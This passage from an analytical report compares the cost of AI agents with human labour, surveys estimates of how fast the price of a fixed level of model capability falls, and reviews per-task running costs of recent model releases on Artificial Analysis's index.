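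Both columns assume that an agent's attempts at a task are independent. METR (2026) lists this as one of several ways of comparing costs, but GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon show that the assumption is wrong. Suppose GPT-5 always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and has an even chance on the rest. Independent attempts would solve 87.5% of the tasks within three tries, but GPT-5 would solve only 62.5%. Each solved task would also cost about 50% more, because the agent uses all three tries on every task it can't do.

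Other assumptions in the formula overstate the cost of retries. An agent that fails early costs less than one that finishes, and a failed attempt may leave useful work behind. The formula also includes the cost of the agent's failures but assumes that people never fail. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and a little over 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. The 12-hour rate is higher than a constant risk of failure would predict, though Ord notes that mixing people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

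Employers can also avoid many retries by dividing the work. Under Ord's rule, a task four half-lives long takes 16 attempts on average, or 64 half-lives of work. If the task can be split into four equal parts, and someone checks each part before the agent continues, the agent needs an average of two attempts per part, or eight half-lives of work. Some tasks can't be split, however, and the checking adds work of its own.

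### The cost of checking

So far, these calculations treat checking as free. It nearly is when a program can test the result, which helps explain why coding suits agents so well. Elsewhere, a person has to read the work. If checking an attempt takes a fraction *v* of the time the task would take a person, each success costs

(*r* + *v*) × expected attempts

as a share of human pay. These are the task lengths, in time horizons, at which an agent and a person cost the same:

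| Checking time per attempt | Ord's rule, tokens at 3% | Ord's rule, free tokens | Weibull, tokens at 3% | Weibull, free tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | no limit | 10.1 | no limit |
| 10% of the task | 2.9 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| 20% of the task | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |

With 20% checking, free inference would lengthen the tasks worth giving to an agent by only 10% to 14%. When people must check the work, inference cost is therefore a minor obstacle, and employers would gain more from an agent that fails less often or whose mistakes are easier to spot.

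### Newer comparisons with human experts

In July 2026, METR (2026) published a direct comparison of spending on people and agents, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that making training 1% faster took people 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500. It based this on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. It then let six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 on each model.

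METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people and agents achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, agents achieve more for the same money. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, because their apparent gains turned out to be noise. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%.

These agents gained much less from additional spending than people did, which is consistent with Ord's flattening curves. But tokens were a small part of the cost. Experiments on rented chips made up roughly 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its set-up wasted many of those experiments. It also thinks making the agents cheaper wouldn't greatly change their expenditure horizons or the best speed-up they reached. The agents had mostly run out of good ideas, and the contest's maintainer described their changes as "mostly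 fiddling with knobs".

The dollar figures are very uncertain. Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120 if a 1% gain costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs them $10,000.

Three months later, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reported a much better result for a newer model. The study gave AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The models and experts decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent wrote the code for both. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

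Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's result on each problem with less than half the computing time on average, although the estimate is very uncertain (a 2.3-fold advantage, with a range of 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost an average of $282, including the chip and every AI agent involved. That is 3% of the $9,123 cost of the experts' attempts, which included pay at $119 an hour. The work would take an expert roughly two weeks.

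Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the effect of extra reasoning by making an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This raised the total cost by 53% and the model's efficiency by an estimated 38%, though the data are also consistent with no gain in efficiency. Its performance was then statistically indistinguishable from that of Opus 5.5, which cost about 30% less. They also found in early trials that better use of prompt caching cut the cost of running the model that chose the experiments about fivefold, without affecting its results.

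The problems suited agents because each came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The experts had been able to see their scores, so the test doesn't show how much worse they would have done without that feedback.

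## How fast the price of a fixed level of capability falls

An employer who can't afford an agent today can wait for a cheaper one. How long they wait depends on how quickly the cost of a fixed level of capability falls. Recent estimates of the decline range from about 40% to 92% a year (a 13-fold fall). They differ so much partly because researchers measure different things.

### Two ways to measure the fall

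One method is to track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a chosen score on a test. The alternative is a quality-adjusted price index, which uses all the models on sale to estimate how the typical price of a given level of capability changes.

In a simple invented market, the two methods agree:

| Month | Model | Capability | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | A | 1 | $10 |
| January | B | 2 | $20 |
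| December | C | 2 | $10 |
| December | D | 3 | $20 |

The average price is the same in both months. But the price of a capability of 2 fell from $20 in January to $10 in December, so the cheapest-model method shows a fall of half. The index shows the same fall, because one more unit of capability doubles the price in both months, and the average model in December is one unit better for the same price.

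Now suppose a fifth model, E, also goes on sale in December, with a capability of 2 and a price of $2. The cheapest-model method gives a tenfold fall, from $20 to $2. The index gives only a fivefold fall, because it averages E with the other models. A buyer who can use E gets the full tenfold price cut, but one who needs something E can't do may have to pay for C or D.

### Following the cheapest model

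*The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests covering maths, science and games of skill such as chess. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, 0.53⁴ or about 8% of the original cost is left after a year, a 13-fold fall.

The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. According to a summary of the research by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the price falls by 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, and by 32% a quarter two years later, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that this is because a company can briefly charge a premium for something no competitor offers. The rate also varies by subject. It is lowest for games, at 7- to 10-fold a year, and highest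 for maths, at 16- to 19-fold.

The main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions. Reaching that score cost $0.30 per question in January 2025 and $0.0004 just under 18 months later, a 725-fold fall. That is about 80-fold a year, far above the average of 13-fold, which would have cut the cost only 47-fold in the same time.

Roodman and Bye call the January 2025 model o3, but Epoch AI's own data list o3's release date as 16 April. They probably meant the smaller o3-mini, which OpenAI released on 31 January, the date in the example. If they did mean o3, the same fall took about 15 months instead of 18.

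The later model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Its launch price in early July was $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens (Artificial Analysis, 2026). OpenAI cut the price by 80% on 30 July (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). $0.0004 would have bought at most 67 output tokens at the launch price and at most 333 at the new one. The example therefore probably uses the new price, and Luna must have answered with very little reasoning. Without the price cut, the 725-fold fall would have been 145-fold.

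An average rate also hides long periods when costs barely change. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, barely moved between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. For most of that period, a buyer who waited for costs to fall at the average rate would have saved almost nothing.

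FrontierMath results also show that the cost of reaching a given score can fall while the price per token rises. In Epoch AI's February 2026 reply to Ord, Denain compared two models that scored about 27%. In April 2025, o4-mini on high effort used about 43 million output tokens for the whole test. In December, GPT-5.2 on low effort used about 5 million, almost nine times fewer. Each token cost roughly three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

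A threefold saving in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold a year, which matches the low end of Denain's rough estimate of 5- to 10-fold for the general trend.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, arrived at the same range with a more careful method. They collected archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on a test. They then dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted this equation to the rest:

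log(cost) = *a* + *b* × log(score ÷ (1 − score)) + *c* × years

The second term adjusts for how well each model did, so *c* is the yearly change in log cost at a constant score. For example, if *c* is −2, the cost falls about sevenfold (e²) each year.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and on a maths competition test. The falls were almost a factor of two smaller when they included all models instead of only the best-value ones. When they split the GPQA models into bands by score, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. This fits Epoch AI's finding that the fall slows as a level of performance gets older.

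The evidence for software work is much thinner, with 21 prices from 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming tasks. The average fall was similar, but the estimate was so uncertain that prices may not have fallen at all. Employers mostly buy agents for work that is more like this test than like multiple-choice science questions.

The average cost to testers of running SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same, and the cost of running GPQA Diamond rose, because newer models were larger or reasoned for longer. Testers who kept up with the latest models got better performance instead of lower bills.

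Earlier estimates were sometimes far higher. Epoch AI had found that the price per token fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Gundlach and colleagues think their figures are lower partly because they counted all the tokens a model uses. They also included many more models and left out the earliest years of the market.

### Adjusting every price for quality

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a quality-adjusted index from 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models. Almost all of these prices came from archived web pages. Zhu also used 4,605 test scores to place 782 models on a single scale of capability, and then fitted an equation to the prices in each 13-month period:

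log(price per token) = *a* + *b* × capability + month effect

Here *b* measures how much more a better model costs at the same date, and the month effects trace the price of constant capability over time. From one month to the next,

change in the index = change in average log price − *b* × change in average capability

From January 2025 to July 2026, the average log price per token rose by 0.07 a year, or about 7%. The models on sale also became much more capable, an improvement worth 0.58 a year in log price at market prices for capability. The quality-adjusted index therefore changed by 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year. Since e^−0.51 is about 0.6, the quality-adjusted price per token fell by 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

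Most of the fall in price came from better models. When Zhu followed each model's own price over time, the fall was only 7% a year. Companies tend to leave an old model's price alone and release a better model at a similar price.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the median list price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to less than 50 cents in early 2026. The two datasets cover different models, so they can't be joined into one series, but together they suggest that much of the fall came before 2025.

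Zhu's index fell unevenly, with half of the total drop coming in February and September 2025. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the data in February, and two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, entered in September. GPT-5 nano accounted for 43% of September's drop.

From January to July 2026, the index rose by about 5%, though the data are consistent with anything from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. The cheapest-model method instead shows a steep fall in 2026. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an analysis of Artificial Analysis data by the software consultancy CatalystNeuro, found that a level of capability that cost $1.22 per task in February cost 2.2 cents in August. If OpenAI's Luna was the cheapest model at that level in August, its price cut accounts for a factor of five in that fall. Zhu's study period ended just as OpenAI made the cut.

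Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens each model used per task only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. The estimates ranged from a substantial fall to a substantial rise, and all were consistent with no change. Zhu withdrew a result for completed tasks that had appeared in an earlier version of the paper.

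### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What it measures | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Lowest cost of reaching a test score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold (92%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a test with the best-value models | April 2024 to October 2025 | 5- to 10-fold (80% to 90%) |
| Zhu | Typical list price per token, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold (40%) |

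Zhu's 40% doesn't refute Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, because a price per token leaves out savings from shorter answers or lower effort settings, which Epoch AI's cost per question includes. Zhu's estimates for completed tasks would be a fairer comparison, but they cover only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest at some level in Epoch AI's data. Zhu concludes that these estimates can't be used to test Epoch AI's result.

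The difference between typical and cheapest models explains only part of the gap between Zhu's and Epoch AI's results. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above the median capability of January 2025, and it fell by 37% a year. Among models that would have been in the top quarter in January 2025, it fell by 57% a year. Both prices fell much more slowly than Epoch AI's cost per question. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from shorter answers, and some from differences in the tests and dates the studies used.

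The estimate depends heavily on the choice of models, however. Zhu's index gives a listing that hardly anyone uses the same weight as a popular one. Zhu had 2025 usage data for 56 models from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. The quality-adjusted price of those models fell about 7-fold in a year, or about 22-fold when Zhu gave more weight to the models that processed more tokens. The sample is small, but it shows that the 40% figure could greatly understate the saving for the models people actually use.

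The cheapest-model method is more useful to someone deciding whether to wait until a particular job becomes affordable. That person needs one adequate model at a good price, and the average price of all models hardly matters to them. Zhu's index is better suited to official price statistics, which have to cover the whole market.

### What makes capability cheaper

Smaller models, which cost less per token to run, can learn to do what only larger ones could do before. In distillation, for example, a developer has a large model write out its reasoning on many problems and trains a smaller model to imitate it. The steps in Zhu's index suggest that small models matter a lot, though the price data don't show whether developers made them by distillation or by other improvements in training.

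Newer models also reason more concisely. Denain notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. AISI found savings of 22% to 60% in output tokens on most of its tests. At a constant price per token, those savings would cut the cost of output by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5 over roughly a year. Most of a 13-fold fall in cost would still have to come from cheaper tokens.

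Better chips and techniques such as speculative decoding further reduce the cost of each token. To separate these causes from competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models. Any company with enough chips can serve an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The researchers divided the fall in open models' prices by the fall in hardware prices. They attribute the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to better algorithms, which include both better models and more efficient ways of running them. To get this estimate, they had to assume that providers' profit margins on open models stayed about the same.

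Prices for closed models fell slightly faster than prices for open models. Closed models that scored between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond also had a sudden price drop that open models didn't have. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that competition caused the sudden drop.

The cause of Luna's price cut is less clear. In *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), published the day before the cut, OpenAI credits improvements in both its models and the way it runs them. Those improvements may be real and large, but OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% only three weeks after launch, so it may also have set the original price well above cost.

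### Reasons to doubt the fast estimates

A small model can look as good as a large one if its developer trained it on the test questions, a problem called contamination. This is a particular risk for the cheapest-model method, because a contaminated small model that reaches the chosen score becomes the new cheapest model even if it can't do equally hard tasks outside the test.

Zhu looked for contamination in the tests that connect older models to newer ones on the capability scale. Six of the nine tests that Zhu could check favoured models from certain years. Contamination could explain this, but so could other differences between models from different years. Removing those six tests left the ranking of models almost unchanged but slowed the estimated fall in prices to between 29% and 32% a year.

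This happened because a price index depends on how far apart the models are as well as their order. Without the six tests, the same difference in capability corresponded to a smaller difference in price, so the index gave less weight to progress in capability. A test can therefore rank models correctly and still exaggerate how fast capability is getting cheaper.

Even without contamination, distilled models may do better on tests than in use. Denain says heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and suspects this makes the price of a fixed level of capability appear to fall faster than it does. He also expects that models below some minimum size can't be good general agents, however developers train them. The price of a model like Inkling 2 Small, which did well on ARC-AGI-1 but badly on ARC-AGI-3, is therefore a poor guide to the cost of newer kinds of task.

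Prices may also have fallen faster than costs. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors are paying for part of the fall. This could explain a large part of one year's fall, but much less of the fall over several years. At 13-fold a year, the price falls about 2,200-fold in three years. If companies charged the full cost at the start and only a tenth of it at the end, the cost would still have fallen about 220-fold, or about sixfold a year.

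By contrast, *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing*, a quick study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated that companies sell many proprietary models at a substantial mark-up. It also found that providers charge very different prices for the same model, which makes list prices a poor guide to costs. Buyers do pay less when a company gives up its mark-up, but the company can do that only once. Part of the rapid early fall in Epoch AI's data may come from shrinking mark-ups, and developers can't repeat that part without first charging a premium for something new.

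### How long buyers have to wait

Suppose a model can do a task, but the cost is *G* times what a buyer will pay. If the cost falls by a factor of *f* each year, the wait in years is

wait = log(*G*) ÷ log(*f*)

If a task is ten times too expensive and the price falls 13-fold a year, the task becomes affordable in log(10) ÷ log(13) = 0.9 years, or about 11 months. The table compares this wait with those at slower rates. For Epoch AI's slowing rate, we assume that the fall slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over the first two years and then stays at 4.7-fold.

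| Rate of fall | 10 times too expensive | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year | 11 months | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold | 7 months | 1.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 5-fold a year | 17 months | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 40% a year | 4.5 years | 9 years | 18 years |

The last column uses the ratio from Ord's example, in which an AI costs $10,000 an hour instead of $1. Even at the fastest rates, the price would take around four years to fall that far. But most buyers would pay more than $1 an hour for an AI that can replace a skilled worker. If they would pay $100, the price only has to fall 100-fold, which takes less than two years at 13-fold a year.

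In Denain's example, a complicated job costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it. He assumes the cost falls tenfold a year, which brings it to $500 after two years. If it fell fivefold a year, it would be $2,000 by then, and if it fell 40% a year, it would be $18,000.

The 40% row is probably too pessimistic for most buyers, because Zhu's rate covers only the price per token. If a task also needed half as many tokens each year, its cost would fall by 70% a year, and the wait for a tenfold reduction would drop from 4.5 years to 1.9. The 13-fold row is probably too optimistic for long agent tasks, because Epoch AI's figure comes from tests with short, checkable answers, and there is little evidence on how fast the cost of software work falls. In both cases, the wait also depends on when the next cheap model comes out.

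A constant delay before buyers can afford new abilities doesn't slow progress. If every new ability at first costs ten times what buyers will pay, and that cost falls 13-fold a year, buyers get each ability 11 months late but still get new ones as often as developers produce them. The pace drops only if each new ability starts out further above what buyers will pay than the last one did.

Suppose *G* doubles every year. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, the wait grows by log(2) ÷ log(13) = 0.27 years each year. Two abilities that developers first demonstrate a year apart become affordable 1.27 years apart, so affordable AI improves at 79% of the pace of the best AI. That figure drops to 70% if the cost falls fivefold a year, and to 42% if the cost falls by 40% a year.

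Ord's worry and Epoch AI's reply can therefore both be partly right. Any one ability may be expensive to run only briefly, but each new ability can start out expensive and stay that way longer than the last.

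## What the newest models cost to run, release by release

A buyer who always wants the newest model saves money only if each release costs less to run than the last. Artificial Analysis keeps the best public record of these costs. It runs new models through its Intelligence Index, a set of tests whose results it combines into one score, and adds up what each model cost to run.

List prices alone give a mixed picture. These are the prices of each developer's flagship model, in dollars per million input and output tokens:

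| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Opus 4.1: $15 / $75 | GPT-5: $1.25 / $10 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: $1.25 / $10 |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5: $5 / $25 | GPT-5.1: $1.25 / $10 | Gemini 3 Pro: $2 / $12 |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1: $10 / $50 | GPT-6 Astra: $10 / $50 | Gemini 4 Argon: $4 / $20 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2: $8 / $40 | GPT-6.2 Astra: $8 / $40 | Gemini 4 Neon: $3 / $15 |

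Anthropic's flagship costs about half as much per token as it did in mid-2025, while OpenAI's output price has quadrupled. Cheaper product lines became more expensive too. Google's mid-priced Gemini 3.5 Flash cost more to run on the index than Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### Why scores from different months don't compare

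Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the index when Anthropic released it on 1 September 2026. Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November, but that doesn't make it the weaker model, because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. The same two models, both at maximum effort, scored as follows on three versions of the index:

| Date of the index | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Start of September | 66 | 61 |
| 9 September | 53 | 53 |
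| Version 5, from 27 October | 49 | 57 |

Fable 5.1 went from five points ahead to eight points behind in two months. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index with harder coding and science tests. Office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each count for a quarter of the score. The new version also widened the gap between the best proprietary and best open models from 3 points to 12. An index point is therefore not a fixed amount of ability, and a buyer whose work resembles only one of the tests might rank the models differently.

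The cost per task changes with the tests as well. Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task on the first of these versions and $7.63 on the second, at the same prices. When Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing this figure in June, it divided the total cost by the number of tasks. It now averages the cost within each test and weights those averages the way it weights the scores. Suppose one test has 1,000 questions that cost 10 cents each and another has 70 tasks that cost $50 each. The old method gives $3.36 per task, while the new one gives $25.05 if the two tests have equal weight.

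The next table groups recent releases by index version. Some token counts are totals for the whole run and others are weighted averages per task, so neither can be converted into the other.

| Index | Model and effort | Released (2026) | Input / output price | Output tokens | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of September | Fable 5, max | June | $10 / $50 | about 85M in total | $3.14 | 62 |
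| | Opus 5, max | July | $5 / $25 | – | $2.34 | 63 |
| | Fable 5.1, max | September | $10 / $50 | 144M in total | $3.76 | 66 |
| Rest of September | Fable 5.1, max | September | $10 / $50 | 78,000 per task | $7.63 | 53 |
| | GPT-6 Astra, max | September | $10 / $50 | 27,000 per task | $3.26 | 53 |
| | Gemini 4 Argon, high | September | $4 / $20 | 62,000 per task | $3.98 | 53 |
| | Opus 5.5, max | September | $4 / $20 | 260M in total | $5.98 | 58 |
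| Version 5 | Gemini 4 Argon, high | September | $4 / $20 | – | $7.68 | 50 |
| | GPT-6 Astra, max | September | $10 / $50 | 54M in total | $6.25 | 57 |
| | Opus 5.5, max | September | $4 / $20 | 173,000 per task | $10.04 | 59 |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon, high | October | $4 / $20 | 123,000 per task | $7.76 | 60 |
| | Fable 5.2, max | November | $8 / $40 | 275M in total | $26.54 | 65 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra, max | November | $8 / $40 | – | – | 62 |
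| | Gemini 4 Neon, xhigh | November | $3 / $15 | about 141,000 per task | $6.44 | 61 |

(Artificial Analysis made small corrections to version 5 in November, which moved some scores by a point. The table uses the later scores.)

### The Claude Fable line

Fable is Anthropic's most expensive line. Its first model, Fable 5, cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports a 5.7% improvement in index score.

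Fable 5.1 has the same input and output prices as Fable 5, but Anthropic cut the price of reading cached text from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 still cost 20% more per task, because it wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens. The lower cache price saved about $1.40 per task, which implies that the model reread nearly 1.9 million cached tokens in an average task. Without that saving, the cost per task would have risen by 64%.

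Anthropic cut each of these prices by a fifth with Fable 5.2. But Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the model as the most expensive to run of 73 comparable models. At maximum effort, it generated 275 million tokens across the whole index, compared with a median of 72.8 million, and took 44 minutes per task, compared with a median of 13.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports a cost of $4.47 per task at low effort on version 5, with costs differing by up to 2.9 times between settings. That puts the most expensive setting, presumably maximum effort, at about $13. By this estimate, Fable 5.2 costs about twice as much per task as Fable 5.1. At the old prices it would have cost $33, about two and a half times as much.

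Ord worries about this pattern, in which a developer lowers the price per token but the cost of using its best model still rises. But Fable 5.2 also scored 16 points higher, and even $26.54 would pay for only 13 minutes of an engineer's work at the $120 an hour Ord uses.

### The cost of rereading

Reasoning tokens used to account for nearly all of the bill. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, another DeepLearning.AI article, gives the cost of running the whole index in November 2025. Multiplying the output tokens by their list price shows how much of each bill was output:

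| Model | Output tokens | Cost of output | Whole bill | Output's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high | 81M | $810 | $859 | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high | 92M | $1,104 | $1,201 | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48M | $1,200 | $1,498 | 80% |

By September 2026, the index had many more tasks for agents, which reread their history at every step. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists a total cost of $8,708, including $5,200 (60%) for the 260 million output tokens.

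Fable 5.2 read 28.3 billion input tokens on version 5, or 103 for every token it generated. Its 275 million output tokens cost $11,000 at $40 per million. At the full price of $8 per million, the input would have cost $226,400, about 20 times as much as the output. If all of it had come from the cache, at 20 cents per million, it would have cost $5,660.

Neither extreme is realistic, because an agent keeps adding new text, which costs $10 per million tokens to store. If *h* is the share of input that the model reads from the cache and the rest is newly stored, then

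input bill = 28,300 × ($0.20 × *h* + $10 × (1 − *h*))

| Share read from the cache | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | $226,400 | $11,000 | $237,400 |
| 90% | $33,400 | $11,000 | $44,400 |
| 95% | $19,500 | $11,000 | $30,500 |
| 98% | $11,200 | $11,000 | $22,200 |
| 99% | $8,400 | $11,000 | $19,400 |

The input costs more than all the model's reasoning and answers unless about 98% of it comes from the cache. If the cached share falls from 98% to 95%, the bill rises by $8,300. Halving the output tokens would save $5,500 directly, plus the savings from rereading fewer tokens later. An agent whose software keeps breaking the cache, for example by changing the instructions at the top of the conversation, can therefore cost more than one that reasons for too long.

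The price of a cached token matters just as much. At Fable 5's price of $1 per million, reading all 28.3 billion tokens from the cache would have cost $28,300. Anthropic's two price cuts since then save $22,600 of that, twice the cost of the output. At OpenAI's price of 40 cents per million for GPT-6.2 Astra, the same reading would cost $11,320. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same prices for fresh input and output, so a buyer who compared only those prices would miss the difference.

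The number of steps may matter more than either price. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra took an average of 24 turns on a test of professional work, while Fable 5.1 took 60. If every turn adds the same amount of text and the model rereads everything each time, 60 turns involve about six times as much reading as 24. Astra's output was also only about a third as long across the index, and it matched Fable 5.1's score for 43% of the cost. (It did worse than its predecessor on the professional test, so fewer turns may have had a price.)

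### What one more point costs

Dividing the extra cost per task by the extra points gives a rough price for each gain. These are the steps between successive models from the same developer, each measured on a single version of the index:

| Step | Extra points | Extra cost per task | Cost per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 4 | $0.62 | 16 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 6 | $1.27 | 21 cents |
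| GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | −$0.33 | none |
| Gemini 4 Argon to Carbon | 9 | $0.08 | 1 cent |
| Gemini 4 Carbon to Neon | 1 | −$1.32 | none |
| Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | 16 | about $13.60 | about 85 cents |

Carbon is the clearest example that better results don't always require higher running costs. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) found that it scored nine points more than Argon for almost the same cost per task, four weeks after Argon's release. Sol, OpenAI's cheaper line, also improved while its costs fell. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) puts the cost per task at $1.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $1.05 for GPT-6 Sol and $0.72 for GPT-6.1 Sol. List prices halved when the first of those drops occurred.

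A comparison of all the models on sale at one time looks much worse for the buyer. On version 5, these are some of the cheapest ways to reach each score:

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Cost per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | about $0.94 | |
| Gemini 4 Neon, high | 60 | under $3.88 | under $1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, xhigh | 61 | $6.44 | over $2.50 |
| Fable 5.2, max | 65 | $26.54 | $5 |

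Going all the way from 57 to 65 multiplies the cost by 28, or about 5.5 points for each tenfold increase in spending. Whether four points are worth an extra $20 depends on the work. A lawyer who would otherwise spend an afternoon correcting a contract might gladly pay it, while a company sorting a million emails would not.

The price of an extra point can also rise when the best model's cost stays the same. When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, customers moving up from GPT-5.6 Sol paid an extra 21 cents per task for each point gained. On 29 September, GPT-6.1 Sol came within one point of Astra at 72 cents per task. Astra's cost hadn't changed, but that last point now cost an extra $2.54 per task. A steeper price for the best results can therefore be a side effect of cheap models improving quickly, which is good for most buyers.

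Scores are rounded to whole numbers, so these prices are unreliable when the gap between scores is small. A reported gap of one point could be anywhere from just above zero to just under two.

### Paying for more effort

Returns diminish within a single model as its effort setting rises. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6 Astra at all five settings on version 5 of its index. The last column shows the cost of the extra output tokens, at $50 per million, for each point gained over the previous setting. This is the cost across the entire index, excluding input tokens.

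| Effort | Score | Output tokens | Minutes per task | Output cost per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3M | 3.1 | |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2M | 6.6 | $44 |
| High | 55 | 25.6M | 8.0 | $123 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3M | 9.4 | no gain |
| Max | 57 | 54.3M | 19.2 | $550 |

Each of the last two points took about 12 times as much output as each of the first nine. Medium, the default setting, uses a third as many tokens as maximum effort and scores five points lower, so a customer who keeps the default pays far less than the headline figures suggest.

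At the highest settings, extra effort sometimes raises the cost without improving the score. At the start of September, Fable 5.1 gained one point from maximum effort, for $1.04 more per task. On version 5, it scored 49 at maximum effort and 50 at the setting below. Franzen reports that on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, Fable 5.2's average cost rose from $6.72 at the high setting to $44.70 at maximum effort, but its score at maximum was lower than at xhigh.

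A small test by the programmer Simon Willison suggests that new models may be getting cheaper at ordinary settings and more expensive at the top one. He asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. In Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, the drawings cost:

| Effort | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18.4 cents | 11.6 cents | −37% |
| Xhigh | 33.9 cents | 17.7 cents | −48% |
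| Max | 63.2 cents | 88.7 cents | +40% |

OpenAI had cut the price per token by 20%, so the newer model must have written about 75% more tokens at maximum effort. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both new models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. One drawing per setting is too little evidence to contradict that, but it is a reason to check which effort setting the claim refers to.

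Most people have little reason to use maximum effort, or even Fable. Anthropic recommends the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most coding and office work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, says Fable 5.2 won't be noticeably better for most purposes and would save it for difficult, complex or long tasks. The French technology magazine LeMagIT, in *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), finds the model less efficient at medium and low effort, so switching to a cheaper model may be a better way to save money than lowering the effort setting.

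Anthropic released Opus 5 less than seven weeks after Fable 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 beat Fable 5 at each of its top three settings on AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks. Those settings cost $17.79, $14.26 and $10.41 per task, compared with $22.30 for Fable 5.

### Gemini 4 Neon and the meaning of a price cut

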